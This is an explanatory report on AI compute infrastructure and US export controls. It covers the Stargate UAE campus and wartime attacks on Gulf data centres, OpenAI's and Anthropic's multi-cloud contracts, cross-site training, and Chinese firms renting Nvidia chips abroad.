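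The evidence that the Gulf builds faster is weaker. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were still in testing about nineteen months after the announcement. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began building a first phase of similar size for OpenAI in June 2024 and had it running by the end of September 2025, about fifteen months later. A war interrupted the Emirati project, so the two timelines aren't directly comparable. The Gulf's advantage may be greater for later phases, if its governments can supply several gigawatts in one place while American sites wait for grid connections.

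In exchange, the developer accepts that it will keep depending on US government approval. Chip makers release a new generation roughly every year, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi needs a new licence to keep up, whereas one in Texas does not. If relations between the two governments worsened, BIS could delay or refuse the next shipment without cancelling anything already approved.

To serve users from a data centre in either country, a developer also has to keep its model's weights there, which creates a risk of theft. Recent Nvidia chips reduce this risk by using encryption to hide the model from the data centre's owner while it runs, but they do not eliminate it. BIS has dropped its general licence requirement for weights, but it could still restrict a particular model by letter. A developer in Abu Dhabi could then lack permission to send its newest model there, even with all its chips running.

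### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The physical risk became clear after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. That same March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that regional facilities linked to 18 US technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese report *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026).

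In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE directly, in a video with a map that purportedly showed its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. Being near the base may help with air defence, but it also puts OpenAI's cluster close to a military target.

Emirati officials have since been revising their plans for the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase is likely to go ahead at the original site with more protection from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread over several sites instead of one. Officials have also considered putting some data centres underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and timing.

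Spreading the campus out would probably affect training more than serving, because a large training run works best with its chips close together. The war also gives developers a reason to keep spare capacity in another country, though a single cloud company with data centres in several countries could provide it.

So far, the war has not driven the large companies away. Speakers at a forum in June said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). People at Gulf technology forums have an interest in saying this, but later announcements support them. In September Microsoft announced plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, partly on data centres and backup cables (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*). Humain's expansion and OpenAI's new agreements followed in the autumn.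 These are mostly plans, which companies can still scale back if fighting resumes or insurance becomes too expensive.

### Packages instead of quotas

The Gulf licences came out of deals with individual governments. The administration also has a more general approach, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of US companies to offer foreign countries a complete AI package, including chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. Each group must name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the Commerce Department selects a proposal, the government can support it with diplomacy, loans, loan guarantees and similar help.

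The American AI Exports Program does not limit each country to a chip allowance, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Suppose Kenya wants a 100-megawatt data centre with about 32,000 GB300s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, those chips would have been more than twice Kenya's basic allowance, so the operator would have needed validated status. Under the program, an American chip maker, cloud company and model developer could propose the data centre together and ask for a government-backed loan. They would still need any licence that the EAR require, because the order does not exempt packages from export controls.

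The programme makes a developer's choice of partners more important. A developer in a successful group gets its models installed along with the chips, and the customer may already be committed by the time competitors approach. But the developer may also have to use that group's cloud and hardware in that country. If packages become common, a developer that joins different groups for different countries could end up using several clouds worldwide, even if it would rather use one.

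Stargate UAE looks much like such a package, since it combines Nvidia's chips, Oracle's operations and OpenAI's models. But the two governments announced it before the programme existed. When the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the chips for G42 and Humain, it described exporting the "American AI technology stack" as work beyond those approvals.

### Should frontier computing be in the Gulf?

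Supporters argue that rich countries with spare electricity will build AI data centres anyway, and that the United States is better off if those centres use American chips under American conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating such deals. The best evidence for the supporters' view is that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. But the concession also suggests that the UAE thought Chinese chips were a poor substitute. If so, Washington might have obtained the same promise for fewer chips.

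The most common objection is that the chips, or their computing power, will reach China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that the administration had not made clear how the Emiratis and Saudis would prevent this. Members of Congress had already scrutinised G42 over its links to Chinese companies, and G42 had said it was selling its Chinese investments and replacing Chinese hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that modern AI servers are huge racks that an inspector can count. Counting racks is a good way to detect large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't reveal whether a Chinese company is renting them through an intermediary, so the customer checks matter more than the inspections.

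Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected on different grounds. In a memo to staff that *WIRED* published in July 2025, he wrote that Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. This objection would stand even if no chip or model ever reached China. In the same memo he defended taking investment from Gulf states, and Anthropic's models are available on Microsoft's chips in the UAE. These positions are consistent if training clusters are much more dangerous than serving capacity, but the two use the same hardware. The 35,000 GB300s licensed to G42 would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for frontier models, if they all worked on one training run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

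Supporters can answer that American companies will operate much of the equipment, and that G42 describes the campus as a place for "low-latency inferencing", meaning quick responses to users. They can also point to the promise of matching investment in the United States, though its value depends on what limits construction there. If American developers lack money, Emirati investment helps them build more. If they mainly lack electricity, as those who favour building in the Gulf assume, extra money adds less American capacity and the Gulf's share of frontier computing is likely to grow.

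The two sides also disagree about who would have leverage once the data centres are running. The host government controls the land and the power supply, and could in principle seize the machines. The United States controls the supply of new chips and much of the technical support, so a seized cluster would fall behind within a few years. This dependence gives the host a strong reason to keep its promises as long as it wants newer chips. It protects model weights much less, because a government could steal a copy of them without seizing the machines, and the developer might never find out.

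## Why OpenAI and Anthropic use several clouds and kinds of chip

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each rent computing power from at least five companies. A shortage of computing power and the suppliers' own investments explain much more of this than export controls do. There is only weak evidence that export controls push developers to spread their work so that no single country or supplier can stop them. Renting chips inside the United States needs no export licence, and most of the sites the two companies have announced are there. They also signed most of their contracts after BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

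### What the two companies have signed

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for several years. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the partnership to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft first declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

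OpenAI's largest contract is now with Oracle, for the Stargate data centres. It also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, and three months later it expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Expands AWS Pact by $100B, Commits to 2 Gigawatts* (2026). A smaller contract, from November 2026, gives it six years' use of AMD chips at the cloud company TensorWave, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). OpenAI has also planned its own sites, including two in Ohio and Texas that it announced with the Japanese investor SoftBank in September 2025.

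Anthropic has used more than one cloud for most of its history. It named Google as its preferred provider in February 2023 and Amazon as its primary one that September. Both providers design their own AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In November 2025 Anthropic added Nvidia chips on Microsoft's cloud, committing $30 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That month Anthropic also announced $50 billion of American data centres with the developer Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York.

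| Developer | Supplier | Size | Main chips | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Nvidia | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Nvidia | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion | Nvidia, Trainium | November 2025, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | About $22 billion | Nvidia | March to September 2025 |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | AMD | November 2026 |
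| OpenAI | Google | Not public | Not public | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | TPU | March 2026, later amended |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Trainium | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia | November 2025 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | May to October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Partners building its own sites | $125.2 billion in rent | Not fully public | From about September 2026 |

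The figures for Anthropic are more reliable because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose its commitments. Its amended filing of 2 November, summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), gives the minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders rely mainly on what its suppliers disclose. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion, while Sean's total for Anthropic is $895.4 billion. The two counts probably treat leases and conditional deals differently, and neither is a forecast of what the companies will spend.

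### Comparing the contracts with the rules

The timing offers little evidence that export controls led OpenAI and Anthropic to use several clouds and kinds of chip. Anthropic was already using both Google and Amazon before BIS issued its October 2023 chip rule. The closest match in timing came in January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate and Microsoft loosened its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider six days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. But work on the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under way, and the rule did not cap computing power inside the United States.

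OpenAI and Anthropic signed their largest contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google after BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025. They signed new contracts faster even though the limits on where American clouds could build were looser than they had been on paper in January. The companies might have been guarding against a future rule, and might not have said so, but adding a second American cloud with more sites in Texas would be a strange precaution against limits on building abroad.

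The choice of chips doesn't fit either. A developer might want Trainium or TPUs if they escaped the controls on Nvidia's chips, but the rules apply to any data-centre chip above the performance limits. Amazon lists Trainium2 at about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives:

$$1{,}300 \times 8 = 10{,}400 \text{ TPP}$$

Trainium2's total processing performance is more than twice the main export-control limit of 4,800, so an exporter would need the same kind of licence to send it to Beijing or Abu Dhabi as to send an H100.

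Anthropic has given other reasons for its choices. When it announced its expanded TPU deal in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited customer demand, the advantages of matching each job to a suitable chip, and resilience. It said the vast majority of the new capacity would be in the United States. Two weeks later it announced up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, including more capacity in Asia and Europe for running models, which it attributed to its growing number of customers there. Anthropic did not mention export controls in either announcement.

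Neither company appears to have attributed any of these contracts to export rules. The closest statement is in Anthropic's filing, where, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns investors that restrictions on chip exports have already affected how the world's supply is allocated, and that further changes could alter the price and terms of computing power. But the restrictions have probably helped American developers. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in Shanghai, it can sell that chip in Texas, or use the same factory capacity to make another one for an American buyer. That should make Nvidia chips slightly easier to get in the United States, which weakens the case for using other kinds.

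The controls have more clearly affected OpenAI's choice of partners in Abu Dhabi, but the first phase of the site there is small compared with OpenAI's American contracts.

Export controls presumably don't force frontier developers to use several clouds, since Google is subject to the same controls as OpenAI and Anthropic but trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own data centres. The main difference is that Google had a large cloud business and its own chips before it needed them for frontier models.

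### More demand than one supplier could meet

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April 2026. The company said in April that consumer growth had hurt reliability at busy times. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, the company was surprised by demand for its coding and office products and scrambled to find capacity. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026) describes a planned increase in capacity from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028.

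The SpaceX contracts are the best evidence of a shortage. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is paying a direct competitor. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the two main agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives. The same analysis found that Anthropic's short-term computing, which costs more than its long-term contracts, came to $5.0 billion in one quarter. Anthropic would have little reason to accept these terms and costs if it had enough capacity from Amazon and Google.

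Late deliveries are another reason to use several suppliers. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, and Anthropic's contract lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. OpenAI has a similar worry about Oracle, which has to borrow heavily to build the capacity OpenAI has ordered. According to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026), Oracle said in November that the contract was fully funded and that any reports to the contrary were wrong. Oracle's statement suggests that some people doubted the funding.

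Electricity is also in short supply. Anthropic has signed some power agreements for as long as 20 years, about four times the length of its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). One of its landlords is TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that will deliver about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic probably wants bitcoin miners for their land and grid connections, since they have little experience with frontier AI.

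The need for power explains the use of many sites better than the use of many cloud companies. Amazon could in principle rent all of these sites and fill them with its Trainium chips. A developer needs several clouds only when each one has promised its power and chips to other customers or wants to keep them for itself. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could do this, since all three develop AI products that compete with its own.

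### Price and bargaining

Lower cost helps to explain why Anthropic adopted Amazon's Trainium chips before the worst of the shortage. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues argued in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Trainium had the lowest total cost per unit of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A chip has to reread a large part of the model's weights for every word or word fragment it generates, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with slower arithmetic can be the better buy for some jobs. Amazon's chief executive also says its chips cost customers much less, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

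Having several kinds of chip also helps a developer negotiate. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips and AMD chips across its providers. The company says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic's bargaining position is strongest before it signs a contract. It now owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, and if it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. If Amazon's Trainium chips turned out badly in 2029, Anthropic could move its work elsewhere but would still have to pay Amazon. It may get more leverage from Anthropic Direct, its plan to lease data centres through partners instead of buying capacity from cloud companies.

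### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppliers have often invested in a developer on the same day the developer agreed to buy from them. In February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon and to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. If Amazon invests the full amount, it will have provided half the money for the extra spending.

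Anthropic has made similar deals. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026, on top of an earlier $8 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, alongside Anthropic's purchase of Nvidia capacity from Microsoft. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as part of a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of its chips from 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. Suppliers may also help pay for Anthropic Direct. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps design and make TPUs, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

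These deals encourage developers to use several clouds in a way that prices alone would not. No single supplier would want to finance a whole frontier developer, and each wants its own chips used. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can therefore raise more by buying from four suppliers than from one. It is hard to say how much these deals changed the choice of chips, because Anthropic was short of capacity and might have bought from all of these companies anyway.

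### Exclusivity, customers and reliability

The end of Microsoft's exclusivity allowed OpenAI to use other clouds but doesn't explain why it wanted them. In April 2026, the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Under the new terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI will generally release products there first. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. In February, OpenAI had also made Amazon the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its system for managing teams of AI agents. These deals were probably part of the reason for changing the agreement with Microsoft.

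Selling through several clouds helps developers reach more customers. Many businesses already have contracts, security reviews and data with one cloud company and would rather buy a model there than sign up with a new supplier. More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Amazon. Serving these customers doesn't require Anthropic to train on Amazon's chips, but it gives the company a reason to make Claude run well on those chips.

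Using several providers also protects a developer when one of them fails, if the others have room for its work. Anthropic seems to have had little spare capacity in 2026. Using several clouds does not protect against a restriction on the model itself, as Anthropic found in June 2026, when it suspended all access to two of its models.

### Making one model work on different chips

The extra engineering depends more on the number of chip types than on the number of clouds. OpenAI can move a program from Nvidia chips at Microsoft to Nvidia chips at Oracle or CoreWeave with fairly modest changes, mostly to networking, storage and security. Moving it to Trainium or AMD chips takes much more work because the chips differ in memory, number formats and connections, and each maker has its own tools for turning a model into instructions. Engineers usually write the code for the most heavily used calculations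 by hand for each type of chip. When they find a faster method on one, they may have to rewrite it for the others or accept slower performance on them.

Even correct programs can give slightly different answers on different chips. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between chips. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip starts with 256 and adds 1 twice, rounding after each step, it gets 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Chips reduce this problem by using more precise numbers for intermediate results, but small differences remain. These usually don't matter, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so may change the rest of the answer.

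Engineers expect some variation, which makes real faults hard to find. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. At the time it was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and said it tried to give users the same quality on all of them.

One of the bugs sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs were specific to TPUs. In one, a faulty setting sometimes caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from the software that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs. Different steps used different levels of precision, so they could give different results for which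 word was most likely, and the program sometimes discarded the best one. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as how many requests the chip was handling at once. Anthropic fixed it by switching to an exact method that was slightly slower.

A company with only one kind of chip could have made all these mistakes, but because Anthropic used three, users reported different symptoms at different times, which Anthropic said made the cause harder to identify. Using several kinds of chip also complicates safety testing. If a developer tests a model on Nvidia chips and then serves it on TPUs, the test results are reliable only if the two versions behave alike.

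Using several clouds also creates more copies of a model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk of theft depends most on the least secure provider. Anthropic told investors that its weights are a valuable target for state-sponsored theft, and the companies that store them include some of its competitors. Anthropic also has to check that encryption and other protections work on each provider's system.

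### Training one model in distant data centres

A developer with several sites can use them for separate jobs, such as training in Texas and serving users from Indiana. Training one model across several sites is much harder. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different training examples. Each site then calculates a gradient, which lists how each of the model's parameters should change. The sites average their gradients and update their copies before the next step.

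The gradient is as long as the model. With 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, it is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second, sending it takes:

$$\frac{16 \times 10^{12}}{400 \times 10^{9}} = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

If each step takes 20 seconds to calculate and the chips then wait 40 seconds for the gradient to cross one link, they are idle two-thirds of the time. With 40 such links, the transfer takes one second. Engineers can also send the gradient in pieces while the chips are still working, or round each number to 4 bits, which cuts the transfer over one link from 40 seconds to 10.

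Distance matters less for this method, because a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which is tiny compared with the transfer time. But that delay would be far too long if a single layer of the model were split between two sites, because the chips would have to exchange results many times within each step. Developers therefore keep those exchanges inside one data centre and send only gradients between sites.

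Large developers have trained single models across several data centres for several years. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, keeping the copies of the model synchronised, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done the initial training of GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft linked a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, over a dedicated fibre network so that it could use both for the same training runs.

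Sites with slower links can synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site makes hundreds of updates to its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. Synchronising every 100 steps would cut the average time spent synchronising in the example above from 40 seconds per step to 0.4. However, the copies diverge between synchronisations, which can make the final model worse. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model of 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, and kept the chips busy at least 83% of the time. That model had a hundredth as many parameters as the one in the example.

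SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could benefit from Colossus 1 without solving the same problem, because it could give the site separate work, such as serving users.

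Reinforcement learning, one of the newer parts of training, also suits separate sites. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distant sites can generate the attempts and send back mostly text, which needs little bandwidth. The training site has to send them new weights occasionally, but they can usually keep working with a slightly old version until the new one arrives. Several medium-sized data centres can therefore contribute to a frontier model without very fast links between them. This also makes it harder to control large training runs by limiting the size of any one data centre, a problem that BIS had to consider in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

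## Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips abroad

Export controls are the main reason Chinese developers train models abroad, though they had little to do with OpenAI's and Anthropic's choice of clouds. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could not import Nvidia's best chips, so they rented them in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and Norway from companies that could import them. Renting them this way was generally lawful until BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026.

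In early 2023, Chinese companies were already using foreign clouds, including American ones, to access restricted chips. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to Data Center Dynamics. By late 2025, ByteDance and Alibaba had moved some of their model training abroad, according to 3DTested.

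### From Nvidia to a Chinese tenant

A typical rental involves four companies. Nvidia makes the chips, and a server maker builds them into racks. A local operator buys the racks and installs them in a data centre. The Chinese developer then rents them, and its engineers log in from China.

The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain in November 2025. Nvidia supplied Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai.

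No step in this chain needed a US export licence. Aivres is an American company, so Nvidia could sell to it freely. Aivres could export the racks to Indosat because Indonesia was not on BIS's 2023 list. Indosat then rented out computing power without shipping anything, and BIS had said since 2009 that this was not an export. If INF Tech had bought the racks itself, even through an Indonesian subsidiary, Aivres would have needed a licence under the headquarters rule and could have expected a refusal.

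Military work was an exception. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for a Chinese customer to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training, and a seller two steps away from the tenant would rarely know what the tenant was training.

Nvidia has defended these sales, telling Wccftech that the rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" (*NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*). It also said its compliance, finance and field teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives chips from Nvidia or a server maker. But this vetting does not restrict whom the partner serves, and the rules at the time did not require it to.

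Renting is less convenient than owning because, according to Tom's Hardware, it brings limited allocations, network delays across borders, queues and less freedom to customise the machines. The delays matter little during training, because the chips exchange results with each other inside one building. But moving the training data there can be slow. One petabyte takes about nine days to send at 10 gigabits per second. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had instead flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

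### Who rented what

The table lists the best-documented arrangements. The last column shows how long each group of chips would take to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model, if the whole group worked on one training run at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| Tenant | Location | Provider | Chips | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s, planned | 1 month |
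| Tencent | Osaka, Japan | Datasection | Most of about 15,000 B200s | 3 months, using all of them |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale | 6,000 GB300s, planned | 6 months |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indonesia | Indosat | About 2,300 GB200s | 16 months |
| ByteDance | Norway | Nscale | More than 2,000 B200s | Up to 21 months |
| Alibaba | Malaysia | Megaspeed | Not public | Unknown |

The Wall Street Journal reported the figures for ByteDance in Malaysia in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported those for Tencent in Japan in December 2025. Only these two sites are large enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The smaller sites are more useful for serving users, running experiments and training smaller models.

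The Norwegian lease became public because Nscale, a British cloud company, applied to sell shares in the United States. According to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Nscale's filing did not refer to ByteDance directly, but a supporting document listed a Singaporean company called Spring as a significant customer. Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales reports that the deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars from Microsoft and Anthropic.

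Nscale has since signed more Chinese customers. Its leases with Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Tencent, are worth about $3 billion, according to a Financial Times report described in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

Alibaba rented chips more indirectly, using Megaspeed's in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company that belonged to a Cayman Islands company Alibaba ultimately owned. This comes from documents Bloomberg reviewed, according to The Next Web's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Alibaba may have wanted to avoid publicity or to protect itself if the rules changed, since it did not need to hide a lawful rental from BIS.

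The claims about Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, are harder to assess. In the summer of 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Renting them there would have been lawful, but the White House also accused the company of obtaining chips illegally. Moonshot has reportedly looked for capacity in Europe too, mainly to run its models, though it also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

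A rental contract does not make banned chips legal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, someone must have brought the chips into China without a licence.

Some of this foreign computing would happen without export controls. ByteDance needs data centres near TikTok's users, and Chinese cloud companies have foreign customers. The controls better explain why these companies train abroad and why they rent chips they could otherwise buy. They also give Chinese developers a reason to use several providers, since a change in the rules or an investigation could cut off any one of them. Another reason may be that a single small operator has too few chips for a large developer.

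### Buying through a subsidiary

No one needed a licence to rent chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but a seller needed one to sell it the same chips. Sending the purchased chips on to China without a licence would be smuggling.

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some sellers were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell to such a subsidiary. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that they did, and that the headquarters rule had never lapsed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, BIS also directed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, which the law firm took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

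BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created itself. If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, anyone who sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence in the previous year may have broken the law. But a seller could cite BIS's own announcement in its defence, so BIS might be reluctant to punish anyone who had relied on it in good faith.

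BIS said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips already in use. A Chinese subsidiary that had bought 10,000 Blackwell chips in 2025 could therefore apparently keep training on them, but a seller would need a licence to send it more. The guidance also did not restrict renting, so a subsidiary that could no longer buy chips could rent them instead.

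Former State Department official Chris McGuire pointed to another problem that BIS had not fixed. Chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that the advanced chips they produced were not for Chinese shell companies (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*).

### How many chips?

No reliable public total appears to exist for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The five arrangements in the table with known numbers add up to about 61,000 chips, but that total includes all the chips in Osaka and assumes that the planned chips arrive. It also leaves out Alibaba and any tenant that has avoided publicity.

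The largest public figure is for chips bought, not rented. Tolomia reports that an unnamed person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that "hundreds of thousands" of chips had reached Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the year before the May 2026 guidance. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not change its position, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. If Nvidia followed that letter, most of these chips must have come from server makers and other resellers, or from AMD, which sells far fewer.

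One way to check this figure is to compare it with electricity supply. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the rate for Humain's expansion in Saudi Arabia, 200,000 chips would need about 620 megawatts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the Asia-Pacific region outside China to have about 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so the chips would use about 4% of it. The figure is therefore physically plausible, but it is still one anonymous estimate. The 620 megawatts, spread over several Chinese companies, would be about an eighth of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic alone planned for 2026.

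The New York Times used investment filings, trade records and industry data to identify 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that build, supply and operate such data centres.

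This count is a better guide to how common Chinese involvement is than to how much computing power it provides, because a building with one small Chinese customer counts as much as one that ByteDance fills. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) goes further in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, saying that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. The count and her claim could both be right, because American hyperscalers own many of the region's large data centres, while Chinese tenants could still be the biggest customers of the independent operators.

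Better estimates would require matching each operator's chips with its tenants, and few operators publish data on either. Even inside China, where researchers can count buildings, published estimates of total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing Chinese access to Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones. They made one list of countries from which smugglers move chips into China and another of countries with chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Next Web notes that the second list was unusual for an enforcement office, since remote use was legal.

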